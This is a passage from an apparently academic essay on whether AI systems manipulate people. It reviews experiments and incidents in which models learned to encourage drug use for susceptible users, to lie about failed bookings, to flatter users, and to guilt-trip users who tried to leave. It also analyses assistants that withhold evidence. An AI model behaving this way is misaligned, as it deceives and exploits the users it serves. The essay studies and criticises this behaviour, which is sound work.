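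The researchers then had most of the therapy users rate harmful encouragement badly. Even when only 2% of users rewarded such encouragement, the model learned to give it to those users and behaved properly with the rest. At first, the model could read notes describing the susceptible users as gullible or overdependent. It learned even faster when the notes differed only in the user's favourite colour, which was red for susceptible users and blue for the others. Without the notes, and with identical opening messages from both groups, the model had to distinguish them during the conversation. It then gave harmful replies in 75% of conversations with susceptible users and 20% of conversations with the others.

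The colour experiment matters most for the question of intent. Targeting vulnerable people looks calculated because a human swindler who does it has to know what gullibility is and why it helps him. A model can encourage drug use whenever the notes mention a red armband without any such knowledge, because all it needs is a link between that cue and a kind of reply.

Attempts to fix the problem worked poorly. Adding ordinary safety data to the training had little effect on the therapy conversations, even when it made up three quarters of the data. It did improve the model's scores on standard tests for sycophancy (flattering and agreeing with users), which could give developers a false sense of security. The researchers also had a second model remove harmful conversations before training. This helped in some settings, but in the booking conversations the model stopped lying about failed bookings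 and started talking users out of booking, for instance by asking whether they really wanted to go to New York in this weather. Selection explains this change well, since a filter removes the replies it recognises and the best-rated of the remaining ones take their place.

No real person suffered in these experiments, so their only support for the effect test's verdict is what the replies encouraged users to do. They are stronger evidence on incentive, because the same model treated users differently depending on which replies those users rewarded. Williams and colleagues concede that parts of the set-up are unrealistic, such as a booking tool that never works, but argue that the results still matter if even a small minority of real users reward harmful replies.

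### The flattering ChatGPT update

In April 2025 a milder version of this happened in ChatGPT, which 500 million people were using each week, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*. On 25 April, OpenAI finished releasing an update to GPT-4o, then ChatGPT's default model. The updated model flattered users, endorsed their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. OpenAI changed the model's standing instructions late on 27 April and began withdrawing the update the next day.

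OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) gives an early assessment of the cause. Engineers had added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, and had also made changes to memory and data freshness. Each change had looked beneficial by itself, but the company believes that together they weakened the main reward, which had been keeping sycophancy in check. The usual checks before release missed the problem because none of them measured sycophancy. Some expert testers thought the model felt slightly off, but OpenAI released it because the users who tried it liked it.

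Selection also happened after training. Hill and Valentino-DeVries (2025), in *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality*, report that engineers built many candidate versions and tested a handful on real users. The winner, called HH internally, was the one that users preferred and came back to most often. The team responsible for ChatGPT's tone warned that HH was too eager to keep conversations going, but OpenAI gave more weight to the usage figures. So even if the training reward had been unrelated to flattery, choosing among finished versions by how often people returned could have favoured a flattering one.

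The result of the effect test depends on which version HH is compared with. HH was worse than the version it replaced, but OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said that the last couple of updates had both been too sycophantic, and Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that these included the version OpenAI went back to. They also describe nearly 50 people who had mental health crises while talking to ChatGPT, of whom nine went to hospital and three died. HH was in general use for only a few days, so most of those cases presumably involved other versions. OpenAI's account suggests that HH meets the incentive test, though nobody outside the company can check this by rerunning the training without the thumbs ratings.

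Nothing in either account suggests that GPT-4o aimed to keep people flattered. The people at OpenAI did have aims, including more frequent use, and they had a warning. Someone applying Baron's standard of recklessness could reasonably ask whether it fits the decision to release HH, which OpenAI calls the wrong call. The company could be reckless by that standard even if the model had no intent to manipulate.

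### Companions that hold on to their users

Companion apps, which offer an AI friend or partner, come closest to the invented assistant. In *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions*, De Freitas, Oğuz-Uğuralp and Kaan-Uğuralp (2025) had GPT-4o play the user on six of these apps, chat for four exchanges and then say goodbye, 200 times per app. On five of the apps, an average of 37.4% of replies to the goodbye used at least one tactic that the researchers classed as emotional manipulation. The rate ranged from 13.5% on Chai to 59% on PolyBuzz. The most common tactic was making the user feel that she is leaving too early, which the invented assistant also does. The sixth app, Flourish, a wellness app run by a public benefit corporation, never used any of the tactics.

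The researchers then tested the tactics on 1,161 people, who talked to a chatbot for 15 minutes, sent a goodbye and were free to leave. After a plain farewell, participants stayed for 16 seconds on average. After a reply like "You're leaving already?", they stayed for 43 seconds. When the chatbot said it had one more thing to tell them, they stayed for 98 seconds and sent another 3.6 messages on average, compared with 0.23 after the plain farewell.

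Neither guilt nor enjoyment explained any of these increases. Curiosity explained much of the effect of the "one more thing" reply, while anger led people to send more messages without staying longer. The researchers read conversations that had continued and found that three quarters of those people had repeated that they were leaving, and that many were just being polite. An investigator who measured only guilt could miss the effect. But participants met the chatbot only once, and De Freitas and colleagues had not expected much guilt without a closer bond. A user who has talked to the same companion for a year may react differently.

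In *Breaking Up is Hard to Do*, Chen and Hiniker (2026) studied such longer relationships by interviewing 16 people who had been in a romantic relationship with an AI companion between the ages of 18 and 25. Thirteen of them also shared parts of their chats. The companions coaxed them to continue conversations and claimed to need their care. One threatened suicide when its user suggested breaking up. Interviews with 16 volunteers cannot show how common this is. Chen and Hiniker conclude that companies design companions to try hard to keep their users, and the companies profit when users invest in the relationship. But the chats don't show why a companion wrote what it did. A line about not being able to live without someone could come from a reward, from the company's instructions, or from romance fiction in the training data. The audit of goodbyes has the same limitation. Flourish's clean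 record fits the incentive explanation, but Flourish differs from the other apps in purpose as well as in how it makes money.

*CharacterFlywheel* (Nie, Guan and colleagues, 2026) gives a rare description of how Meta trained 15 successive versions of a model for AI characters on Instagram, WhatsApp and Messenger, with the stated goal of raising engagement. One step closely resembles the invented procedure. A model writes several replies to each of many user messages, a scoring model picks the best reply to each message, and the developers train the next version on the chosen replies that score high enough. The score is based mainly on paid annotators' judgements of which reply is more engaging. As an extra signal, the developers added a prediction of whether a real user would write again within ten minutes. Seven of the eight publicly released versions increased engagement, one of them by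 19.4% on a measure of how much active users engage.

The engineers knew of some of the dangers and decided against rewarding predicted user reactions directly, partly because of what they call ending bias. People often give a thumbs-up at the end of a conversation, where thanks and good wishes are common, so a model that predicts thumbs-ups learns to overrate flattery. The main response measures that Nie and colleagues list include emojis, preachiness and needless refusals, but not pressure on users who want to leave. Their report shows that companies select replies that keep people talking, though it doesn't show that this taught Meta's characters to use guilt.

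It also shows why anyone applying the incentive test can't assume that a habit grew during training because it was rewarded. The engineers hid all emojis from the scoring model, so emojis could no longer earn a reward. The average number of emojis per reply still rose from 0.2 to 0.48 over 120 training steps, because the model copied the style of earlier messages and training amplified it.

*Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs* (2026) reports that conversations went on for more than twice as long after a message expressing romantic interest, whether the user or the chatbot had sent it. This is a correlation, and people who are already attached may both talk longer and invite romance. But a scoring model trained on such logs could still favour romantic replies, because it learns which features occur in long conversations, whether or not those features make them long.

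### Whether manipulation needs a motive

Pepp and her co-authors report in their article for Cardiff University that most philosophers who work on manipulation require an intention, though it can be unconscious. Baron and Kate Manne are among them. Manne imagines a woman called Joan who gives her relatives extravagant presents. The presents make them feel guilty for neglecting her, which is why she gives them. Manne counts this as manipulation even though Joan is unaware of her motive and would sincerely deny it.

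Like Joan, the engagement assistant makes people feel guilty for not giving it enough attention. But Joan's motive affects what she does. If her relatives began to visit every week, or if her presents left them unmoved, she would presumably change her approach. The assistant makes the same remark whether or not it works. Baron and Manne do not require a manipulator to be aware of her motive, but they still require a motive, which the assistant lacks.

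One argument for keeping this requirement is that without it too much counts as manipulation, such as the case of the stranger who reminded Daniel of his former partner. Another is that calling someone manipulative usually criticises her for showing too little concern for the other person, and it is odd to criticise something for this if it could not have shown any. On this view the guilt line is a hazard, like a badly designed stair. Someone may be to blame for it, but the assistant did not manipulate anyone.

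Other philosophers, such as Allen Wood, do not require a motive, and Barnhill's definition leaves the matter open. The main argument for doing without one is that the user's situation is the same whether or not the assistant has an aim. She feels guilty and stays, and the remark is there because it makes people stay. Klenk's later view also drops the aim and uses a function instead. In Cardiff University's *Types of Social Influence and Manipulation Without Intention* (2024), he grants that saying YouTube's recommender wants people to stay is a metaphor, but holds that what the system optimises for supports it. His earlier chapter *Manipulation, injustice, and technology* (Klenk, 2022) starts with the person who has been influenced and explains manipulated behaviour by an injustice, which need not involve anyone's intention.

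A third group considers it imprecise to call machines manipulative, and holds that people who say an app manipulates them mean that the company does. This is often right, as it would be for a company that told its chatbot to use guilt. It does not fit the engagement assistant, whose developer neither planned the habit nor knows about it. A defender could answer that the developer was merely careless, so this is a case of negligence rather than manipulation. A weaker version of the view holds that it hardly matters whether the word is literally true of machines, if it helps people deal with them.

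Joan's case may help narrow the disagreement. On Manne's account, she is a manipulator because she has a motive that would lead her to try something else if the presents stopped working. In the engagement case, the training process responds to failure in this way. Over many rounds, it drops lines that no longer keep people talking and spreads lines that do. The developer's training and the assistant together behave a little like Joan, only more slowly, while the assistant alone is more like one of her presents. The claim that there is no manipulator is therefore more convincing when applied to the finished assistant than to a company that keeps retraining its assistant on whatever held users longest, even if nobody there reads the lines that training selects.

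### A message produced by chance

To find out which replies score well, training has to try some rare ones. Suppose that in the first round, by chance, the assistant tells a user that it will have nobody if she goes, and she stays for an hour. She is worse off than she meant to be, so the effect test gives a "yes". Training has not yet rewarded the message, so the assistant cannot have sent it because it scores well, and the incentive test gives a "no". The intent test also gives a "no". These are the same results as for the outdated drug dose, and it seems right to call the message an accident.

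If the procedure then rewards the message and the assistant starts repeating it, the same words meet the incentive test. This change is gradual. In the reweighting example, the guilt line makes up 3% of replies after one round, but it would have made up 2% anyway, so the reward explains only about a third of its uses. After ten rounds, the reward explains 96%. Measuring this share makes the vague "partly" in the selection condition more precise, though someone still has to decide how large the share must be.

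The developer samples unusual replies to find profitable ones, which could be an argument for a stricter verdict. But this explains why the assistant tried something unusual, not why it tried this particular reply, since a joke or a question about her garden would have served the search equally well. The developer is still responsible for testing unusual replies on real users without checking them first.

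### A model that represents the user's weakness

In the second variant, the assistant notes in its private reasoning that the user is lonely and concludes that guilt will keep her talking. If this reasoning determines what the assistant writes, the assistant has a represented aim and chooses guilt because it works. The case is then a "yes" on all three tests, like the swindler's.

Williams and colleagues looked for such reasoning by giving a trained therapy model a private scratchpad. With a simulated restaurant owner who was trying to give up methamphetamine, the model wrote that it needed to validate his beliefs "to keep him coming back to therapy", and then advised him to take a small dose. In most cases, though, the model justified its harmful advice as good for the user, and it only rarely stated an openly harmful purpose. The researchers had also told it to keep asking itself for the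 root of its motivation, so it was almost certain to write something about motives. They had not used written reasoning during training, so the model may have learned the behavior first and then made up reasons to fit it, as people often do. They drew no firm conclusion about intent.

A system can also represent a user's weakness without aiming to exploit it. A good therapist's assistant, for example, should register that a user is lonely so that it can suggest she call a friend. A system meets the intent test only if it predicts that guilt will keep her from leaving and chooses guilt for that reason. It doesn't have to represent the guilt as unwarranted or her staying as bad for her.

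### Telling a habit from an aim

The easiest evidence to get comes from the behavioural test for intent, which changes what works on the user. Offering the assistant a new means that training never rewarded, such as a button that schedules a message for the next morning, is more revealing. A system that aims to bring users back has a reason to press the button, which a habit of saying a certain sentence would not give it.

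Williams and colleagues found some transfer of this kind. A model trained only to advise people on risky choices also lied about bookings when they moved it to the booking conversations. That rules out a habit tied to one phrase, but the model could still have a broad habit of writing whatever pleases people. A broad, flexible habit may differ from an aim only in degree.

Another approach infers a goal from behaviour. *When Chatbots Accommodate* (2026) applies inverse reinforcement learning to companion chatbots, calculating which reward would best explain their replies. This can reveal, for example, that a chatbot treats attached users differently from others. It cannot settle whether the chatbot has intent, because the calculation fits a reward to any regular behaviour. Applied to the guilt line after 20 rounds, it could well yield a reward for long conversations, although the assistant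 represents no such goal.

The remaining option is to look inside the system, which is the task of interpretability research. One common tool is a probe, a simple classifier that detects a piece of information, such as whether the user is lonely, from the model's internal activity. A probe shows that the information is there, but not that the model uses it. To test for use, researchers change the internal activity and check whether the replies change.

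*Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships* (2025) reports a randomised study in which researchers adjusted a model's internal activity along one direction to make it more or less inclined to seek a relationship. People talked to the different versions over a month. The relationship-seeking versions made people more attached, most of all at moderate strength. Distress at being separated from the AI grew in every group, and it grew faster the more relationship-seeking the model was. But the direction the researchers adjusted governs how the model talks, and a model can talk in a clingy way without having a goal that this serves, just as the engagement assistant does.

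To establish an aim, an investigator would have to show that the model predicts whether the user will stay, that its predictions differ between possible replies, and that changing those predictions changes which reply it gives. An investigator with enough labelled conversations can use probes to look for a prediction, then adjust the model's internal activity to test whether the prediction matters. It is much harder to study predictions about replies the model never writes, since the model may not compare replies in any one place or in a form people would recognise. Finding all three would be strong evidence that the model represents an aim, but failing to find them would be weaker evidence that it doesn't, because nobody can yet fully explain how a large model produces its replies, and an aim that one probe misses could be encoded elsewhere.

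## A deliberate but harmless nudge toward a true belief

Unlike the engagement assistant, the health assistant in the nudge case has an aim, which is to correct a woman's false belief about the flu injection. In the original version, it uses a truthful remark about nurses. The case is harder when an assistant steers someone by leaving things out.

Suppose the woman asks what research has found. The assistant knows of a trial in which people injected with the vaccine and people injected with salt water fell ill equally often over the following week. It also knows of a study in which vaccinated people fell ill more often. The study's figures are correct, but most of the vaccinated participants had small children, and parents of small children catch more colds. The assistant predicts that the woman would take the study as proof that the injection makes people ill, so it describes only the trial.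 She concludes, correctly, that the injection will not give her flu.

### How the tests apply

The incentive test gives a "no", as in the original version. The intent test seems to give a "yes", because the assistant decided what to leave out by predicting how it would affect her. It is less clear whether the assistant also lacked due regard for her reasoning. An investigator could check by giving it a sound study that counts against its conclusion. If the assistant reports the study, it is leaving out only bad evidence, but if it hides the study, it is leaving out any evidence against its conclusion.

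The result of the effect test depends on the kind of harm. The woman suffers no outcome harm, since she believes something true and is no worse off in health or money. Whether she suffers process harm depends on what counts as reasoning well. In *Manipulative Actions*, Noggle (1996) proposes that people should ideally attend to a belief if and only if it is true and relevant to the situation. He therefore counts deliberately omitting relevant information as manipulative. One of his examples is a charity that doesn't tell donors how much of their money goes on overheads, including large salaries.

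The same ideal also rules out red herrings, meaning true but irrelevant facts that distract people from what matters. The assistant therefore damaged the woman's reasoning by hiding the study if it is relevant, but would have damaged it by mentioning the study if it is a red herring. Someone who knows about the small children will give the study almost no weight, but the woman doesn't know about them, so the study looks highly relevant to her. Noggle admits there is no procedure for deciding what is relevant.

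### The nudge over a hundred claims

The method's main drawback appears only when the assistant uses it on many claims. One way to measure it is the Brier score, which is the average squared difference between a person's credence in each claim (how probable she thinks it is, from 0 to 1) and the claim's truth value (1 if true, 0 if false). A lower score is better.

Suppose the assistant tries to convince its users of 100 claims, of which 80 are true and 20 are false. It leaves out the evidence against each one, sincerely believing that evidence to be misleading. Untouched users, who never talk to the assistant, have a credence of 0.4 in every claim. Nudged users have a credence of 0.8 in every claim, so their score is

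0.8 × (1 − 0.8)² + 0.2 × (0 − 0.8)² = 0.032 + 0.128 = 0.16

A third group sees all the evidence on both sides and can tell most of the true claims from the false ones.

| Users | Credence in true claims | Credence in false claims | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Untouched | 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.32 |
| Nudged | 0.8 | 0.8 | 0.16 |
| Shown all the evidence | 0.9 | 0.3 | 0.026 |

The nudge halves the error compared with no contact, but leaves it about six times as high as full disclosure would. An investigator who measures harm by accuracy of belief will therefore find the nudge harmless if the baseline is no contact, but harmful if it is full disclosure.

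The nudged users are well calibrated overall, since they are 80% confident and 80% of the claims are true. But they are as confident in the assistant's 20 errors as in the 80 claims it got right, so they can't tell which claims are wrong. The assistant left out the evidence that would have warned them. On the false claims, the nudge raises their error from 0.16 to 0.64. If they act on every claim they think more likely than not, they will act on all 20 errors, while users who have seen all the evidence will act on none.

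How much the nudge helps depends on how often the assistant is right. If a share *p* of its claims is true, nudged users score 0.64 − 0.6*p* and users who are not nudged score 0.16 + 0.2*p*. The scores are equal when *p* is 0.6, so an assistant that is right less than 60% of the time makes its users' beliefs worse on average.

The example assumes that people can weigh the evidence when they see it, which the health assistant doubts. If the counter-evidence instead confuses them, so that their credence is only 0.5 in true claims and still 0.3 in false ones, their score is 0.218, which is worse than with the nudge. Full disclosure scores better than the nudge only if their credence in the true claims reaches about 0.58. Much of the argument about well-meant omission is therefore about how well people handle misleading evidence.

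Rules based on harm in single cases are badly suited to this kind of loss. The European Commission's 2021 proposal for an AI law would have banned manipulative AI only where it led to physical or psychological harm. In Rathenau Instituut's *AI and manipulation*, an interview about that proposal, the policy analyst Tjerk Timan objects that most such harm is long-term and cumulative. The nudged users' loss would not show up in any single conversation about a true claim.

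### Rational manipulation

Breakey (2023), in *Is Rational Manipulation Permissible?*, discusses almost exactly this case, which he calls rational manipulation. A persuader argues for a thesis that she sincerely believes is true and justified. She deliberately withholds a fact that the other person might take as important evidence against it, because she thinks it might mislead him. He has no compelling reason to expect her to withhold it.

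The last condition excludes a good deal of ordinary persuasion. People know that a salesperson will not list the product's faults, and nobody expects a science teacher to bring up conspiracy theories. Breakey also accepts putting the best evidence first and leaving something out for lack of time. But lack of time is a weaker excuse in a long conversation, and an AI assistant can rarely use it because it can add a paragraph with almost no effort. A health assistant is in the ambiguous position that Breakey describes for doctors. Patients expect a doctor to stick to the science, but also to mention whatever she thinks they would find relevant to their decision.

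Breakey gives three reasons why rational manipulation wrongs people. First, the listener doesn't consent to it. A persuader is more convincing if she seems to be giving the whole picture, so her method works only while he doesn't know about it. Second, Breakey thinks she fails to respect him as someone who can reason, because she works around his supposed weakness when she could have discussed the evidence with him. Third, his beliefs guide his life and are his to form, even if she reasons far better than he does.

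Hiding the study also has practical drawbacks. A belief formed without seeing the counter-evidence is fragile. If a friend sends the woman the study next month, she will have no answer to it, and she may also find out that the assistant knew about it. She might then stop trusting the assistant on subjects where it is right. The persuader may also be wrong, and Breakey points out that people tend to overrate their own judgement. By hiding the study, the assistant loses a chance to learn from her reply, for example that she had an allergic reaction after her last injection. The legal scholar Sunstein (2025) has a similar worry about welfare in *Evaluating Manipulation*, since a manipulator displaces the choice of the person whose life is at stake.

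### The case for managing what people see

Some philosophers defend epistemic paternalism, the practice of controlling the information people receive, without consulting them, to improve their beliefs. In Alvin Goldman's standard example, judges often keep a defendant's past misconduct from jurors, who might give it too much weight. Breakey replies that jurors know such rules exist. A drug regulator may likewise demand a certain kind of trial, but researchers who submit their work know about that demand and accept it.

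This reply suggests that the assistant could fix the problem by telling users at the start that it leaves out studies it considers unreliable, and offering to list them. The omission would then no longer be rational manipulation, because users would expect it and could ask for more. A clause in the terms of service would hardly be enough, since few people read them.

Kristoffer Ahlstrom-Vij argues that interference of this kind does not threaten autonomy where true beliefs matter only as a means to something else, such as safe medicines. Breakey thinks it depends on whether the person herself values her beliefs only as a means, and that people plainly do value working things out for themselves. He may be generalising too far, since someone who asks about a flu injection during her lunch break may want only the right answer. But the assistant could ask whether she would rather work it out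 herself, and without asking it can only guess.

Stephen John makes a stronger case for concealment, based on public trust in climate science. He argues that ordinary people have an idealised picture of how scientists work, so when they see normal practices, such as leaving out certain data sets, they wrongly conclude that the results are unsound. John thinks experts should therefore communicate in whatever way best serves the public's interest in having true beliefs, even if that means hiding how the work is done. In terms of the Brier example, these people see all the evidence and end up with worse beliefs because of it.

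Breakey objects that John treats people's beliefs as instruments, and that secrecy leaves the idealised picture in place, where it could mislead them again. David Godden distinguishes a person's epistemic situation from her epistemic agency, which is her ability to reach true beliefs herself. An omission can improve her situation by giving her a true belief while weakening her agency. Godden would allow such interference only if it eventually enables her to understand and endorse it. Years of schooling may pass this test, but omitting a single study almost certainly doesn't. Breakey leaves room for exceptions in rare, urgent cases with very high stakes, but the woman's question about her flu injection is not one of them.

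### Whose standard makes a belief faulty

People who define manipulation as causing faulty mental states disagree about which standards determine what is faulty. Noggle's early work uses the influencer's own standards, so someone manipulates if she tries to give another person a mental state that she herself considers faulty. Jason Hanna and others use objective standards. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Barnhill thinks ordinary usage is inconsistent on this point.

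The assistant sincerely considers all the omitted evidence misleading, so by its own standards it manipulates no one on any of the 100 claims. By objective standards, it misleads people on the 20 false claims, where the omitted evidence was sound, even though it did the same thing for the same reason each time.

Noggle's version has the advantage of treating manipulation like lying. Someone who sincerely passes on a falsehood is not a liar, and an assistant that sincerely misjudges a study is arguably just mistaken. But the more overconfident a system is, the less often it counts as manipulative under this standard. The standard is also hard to apply to an AI system, because the investigator has to find out how the system itself rated the study. The objective standard avoids that problem, but it requires the investigator to know who was right about the evidence. The influencer's own view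 seems more important for an accusation of manipulation. The objective standard is better for measuring damage to users, since they are equally misled whatever the assistant believed.

In *Interpersonal Manipulation*, Klenk uses an example to test the influencer's standard. Kelly wants Bart to vote for Joe Biden, and Klenk assumes for the sake of argument that ample evidence supports doing so. But because of whom Bart trusts, he can take in only information that supports Donald Trump. Kelly therefore appeals to Bart's love of donkeys, the symbol of Biden's party. Kelly thinks people should form beliefs only on reasons available to them, so by his own standard he has given Bart a faulty belief, although the conclusion is correct. The definition implies that Kelly manipulated Bart, but Klenk is unsure. The health assistant is easier to defend than Kelly, because the trial it describes is a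 good reason for the woman's belief, and she can understand it.

### The surgeon who says "90% survival"

A surgeon can nudge a patient without leaving anything out. Some evidence suggests that patients are more likely to choose an operation if they hear that 90% of patients survive it than if they hear that 10% die. Suppose a surgeon says "90% survival" because she thinks the operation is best for her patient. Both descriptions contain the same information, so this is not rational manipulation. Breakey excludes framing from his definition, though he thinks it can still be wrongly paternalistic.

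Defenders of nudging point out that the surgeon has to say something. Even if she gives both figures, one has to come first. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy answers with the example of Jones, who is on a crowded underground train on his way to a job interview. He is bound to bump into other passengers, and he uses this to bump a rival candidate out of the door just as it closes. Some bumping was inevitable, but that doesn't excuse him. Similarly, the surgeon cannot avoid framing the risk, but she is still responsible for choosing a frame because of its effect.

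The story leaves open what the surgeon should say instead, but one reasonable rule is to describe every option in the same terms. Suppose the alternative is a drug that 88% of patients survive. If the surgeon says that 90% survive the operation and 12% die on the drug, both figures are true, but the difference of two percentage points sounds much larger than it is.

On several accounts, the verdict depends on why the surgeon chose the frame. Noggle allows for non-rational persuasion that improves someone's decision, for example by making their emotional response fit the facts better. If the surgeon expects "10% die" to cause panic out of proportion to the risk, and gives the survival figure to prevent it, she is not manipulating her patient in Noggle's sense. Klenk would ask whether she chose her words because they help the patient see his reasons. If she chose them only because they get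 more signatures on consent forms, she is manipulating him on Klenk's account, even if the operation saves his life.

Moti Gorin's stricter definition counts framing effects as manipulative, whatever the surgeon's motive, because they do not reliably track reasons. Cohen (2025) replies in *An Elusive Concept* that a friendly pat on a discouraged colleague's shoulder doesn't track reasons either, and nobody would call it manipulation.

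### Doing the right thing for the wrong reason

Massimo Renzo's account explains how the surgeon could manipulate a patient into a correct decision. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Renzo holds that a manipulator intentionally interferes with someone's efforts to respond to reasons, so that the person either fails to do what they have reason to do or does it for the wrong reason. A patient might agree because "survival" sounds reassuring, when he would have refused on hearing "10% die". The actual odds don't explain his choice, so on Renzo's account the surgeon manipulated him if she intended this.

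Renzo also answers the objection that a manipulator who only wants to help isn't using anyone. A manipulator who helps someone reach her own goal still imposes an end on her, because he doesn't leave her free to decide whether and how to pursue that goal.

On Renzo's account, the verdict on the original nudge depends on why the remark about nurses convinced the woman. Nurses know more than most people about vaccines, so their choices are some evidence that the injection is safe. If she reasoned this way, she responded to a reason, although a weaker one than the biology would have given her. If she simply wanted to be like other people, she reached the right belief for the wrong reason. If the hospital requires its nurses to have the injection, their example is much weaker evidence than it seems, and an assistant that knew this would have misled her with a true statement.

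Omitting the study is harder to judge by Renzo's standard. The woman believed the right thing because of a good trial, and would probably have reasoned worse if she had seen the study. The assistant arguably helped her respond to the actual reasons, but it interfered with her effort to weigh the evidence she would have considered important. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that such accounts have to specify which kind of reasons matter. Until they do, they leave this case undecided.

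### Manipulation that may not be bad

Shlomo Cohen would readily call the nudge manipulative, but he denies that this counts against it. In *An Elusive Concept*, he describes Michael, who advises his friend Rachel to stop looking for a job and take a master's degree. Michael gives the advice because it is excellent. He plans to do the same, but he has noticed that Rachel compulsively does the opposite of whatever he does, so he hides his enthusiasm to keep her from guessing his plans. Cohen thinks that Michael is manipulating her, although he gives her only good reasons and wants what is best for her.

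Like Michael, the health assistant hides a truth to prevent an unreasonable reaction. But Michael's own plans would trigger a quirk in Rachel and have no bearing on whether the degree is a good idea for her. The study does appear to bear on whether the injection is safe, and the woman would have reasoned about it and might want to judge the safety for herself.

Cohen argues in *How to Think about the Basic Moral Status of Manipulation* that no wrong-making feature, such as deception, exploitation or disrespect for autonomy, is present in every case of manipulation. He concludes that manipulation is not wrong in itself, not even in a way that other considerations could outweigh. He also denies that it is inherently bad, because it makes cooperation easier and helps people past psychological barriers where rational persuasion fails or backfires. In *Manipulation and Respect for Persons* (2025),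 he rejects the claim that manipulating people necessarily shows disrespect for them.

One objection is that Cohen reaches this conclusion by using the word "manipulation" very broadly, whereas most people use it to criticise. Klenk also counts many harmless influences as manipulation, yet he told the Rathenau Instituut that the manipulator's negligence is always a failing, even if the result is good. In his paper, he says that the wrongness of manipulation depends on whether the situation calls for persuasion, and that lovers may legitimately manipulate each other. A medical question does seem to call for persuasion.

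Even if Cohen is right about manipulation in general, his defence only weakly supports the health assistant. The defence is strongest where rational persuasion doesn't work, and the assistant never tried rational persuasion. The assistant could have described the study and added that most of the vaccinated participants had small children, who bring home colds.

### Whether an honest explanation would have worked

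Experiments on false beliefs suggest that explanation often works better than the assistant assumed. In *Durably reducing conspiracy beliefs through dialogues with AI* (2024), Thomas Costello, Gordon Pennycook and David Rand asked people to describe a conspiracy theory they believed and the evidence that convinced them. GPT-4 Turbo then argued against the theory over three rounds of conversation. Their belief fell by about 20% on average, and the effect was still there two months later.

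This could have been due to the facts the model gave, or to its politeness and apparent authority. The same researchers tested these explanations in *Just the facts* (2025) by changing the model's instructions. When they told it to persuade people without using facts or evidence, it lost most of its effect. That is fairly direct evidence that the facts caused most of the effect, at least for beliefs of this kind.

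The model was also answering evidence the believers had raised themselves, so it couldn't succeed by hiding that evidence. This is close to the honest approach the health assistant didn't take, and it weakens the claim that people who see misleading evidence will inevitably be misled. It doesn't show that every user would have coped with the study about vaccinated parents, because the participants were willing to discuss their beliefs at some length, and explaining a flaw in a study may be harder than refuting a well-known conspiracy theory.

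Accurate statements also don't rule out rational manipulation. In the 2024 study, a professional fact-checker rated nearly all of a sample of the model's claims true. The health assistant would get a perfect score on the same check, because everything it told the woman was true. To detect what it did, an investigator would have to compare its answer with the evidence it had but deliberately left out.

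## A motivational push that the user asked for

Some users ask an assistant to influence them, as the man with the fitness coach did, whereas the woman who asked about the flu injection had not asked the assistant to manage what she saw. A doctoral student who is behind with her thesis might make a request like the man's. On Sunday evening, she tells an assistant to message her at six every weekday morning until she finishes her current chapter. She asks it to shame her if she is still in bed, cheer her on once she is writing, and leave her alone for the day if she types "stop". On Tuesday she sleeps through her alarm. The assistant truthfully reminds her that she called this chapter the most important thing in her life and that she hasn't added a word to it since Sunday. She feels ashamed, gets up and writes 600 words, and the assistant congratulates her.

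### Why the tests disagree

A bare intent test flags the message as manipulative. The assistant meant to get her out of bed, and it chose those two facts because it predicted they would sting. She already knew both, so the message gave her no new reason to write. Her request for this treatment doesn't affect the test's result.

An effect test based only on outcomes does not classify the message as manipulation. The message caused the user a minute or two of discomfort, but it also got her to write 600 words that she had meant to write and otherwise would not have.

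A test for process harm gives no clear result, because the result depends on whether her shame is a faulty mental state. She did break a resolution, so some embarrassment seems fitting, but feeling like a failure as a person over one late start does not. The message also moved her attention from the warm bed to the chapter, which matters more by her own standards, so it may have corrected her attention while distorting her emotions. The message only made a known fact more vivid, and that is not clearly a fault either. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out that graphic pictures of the dangers of smoking are not obviously manipulative, even when they contain no new information for the people who see them.

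### What permission changes

None of these tests takes into account whether the user authorised the influence, so the requested push and the harmless nudge got identical results. Yet the same act can be right or wrong depending on whether the person affected has permitted it. *Consent and the Formation of Preferences* (Blog of the American Philosophical Association, 2026) gives two examples. A guest may take an ornament home if his host has offered it as a gift, and a surgeon may perform an operation that could cure or kill a patient if she has chosen it. But the guest would be wrong to take the ornament if he had threatened the host with violence to get it.

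Manipulation can also invalidate permission. Medical ethicists widely hold that a patient's consent is not valid if someone manipulated him into giving it. By the same reasoning, users have not validly permitted an app to use guilt if it made them feel guilty until they switched the guilt setting on.

Philosophers and AI researchers disagree about whether an influence can still be manipulative when the person has validly permitted it. Carroll and colleagues argue that someone who is aware of an influence and meaningfully assents to it is being persuaded, not manipulated. They suggest that a user could consent to influence by asking a recommender system to get her to learn more mathematics. On this view, the student's assistant is persuading her.

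They also hold that someone who is aware of an influence but does not assent to it is being coerced. That excludes open manipulation such as nagging, which parents can recognise and still refuse. Noggle (2021) notes in *Manipulation in Politics* that peer pressure and guilt trips also seem manipulative when people are well aware of them. Awareness of a guilt trip is therefore not enough to make it persuasion, so the argument has to rest on assent.

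It would also be odd to call the six o'clock message persuasion, because it gave the student no new reason to write. One could instead call it manipulation that she has permitted. This fits Patricia Greenspan's view that manipulation, when it is wrong, violates the terms of a relationship, which vary from one relationship to another. Here the student set the terms herself. Sarah Buss denies that an autonomous person would always reject manipulative influence, and her main example is romantic love, which often involves a good deal of it.

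When a gentler method would work equally well, it matters whether the message is labeled persuasion or permitted manipulation. The assistant has no particular reason to avoid persuasion, but arguably still has some reason to prefer the gentler method over manipulation, even when the manipulation is permitted.

### Pressure and weakness of will

Several philosophers think pressure can be manipulative without trickery. Michael Kligman and Charles Culver, for example, hold that influence becomes manipulative when the influencer stops trying in good faith to convince the other person that an action fits her own assessment. Instead, he engineers her assent by pressing on features of her motivation that he thinks he can exploit. This describes the six o'clock message fairly well, except that the student needed no convincing because she already thought she should write.

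In *Pressure, trickery, and a unified account of manipulation*, Noggle (2020) tries to explain what pressure and trickery have in common. He argues that manipulative pressure works only if the target acts akratically, meaning against her own better judgement. Suppose a father thinks his daughter should not have a new phone, but buys her one to stop her nagging. By his own standards he has made a mistake, just as he would have if she had tricked him into a false belief. Noggle concludes that manipulation is the attempt to get someone to make a mistake.

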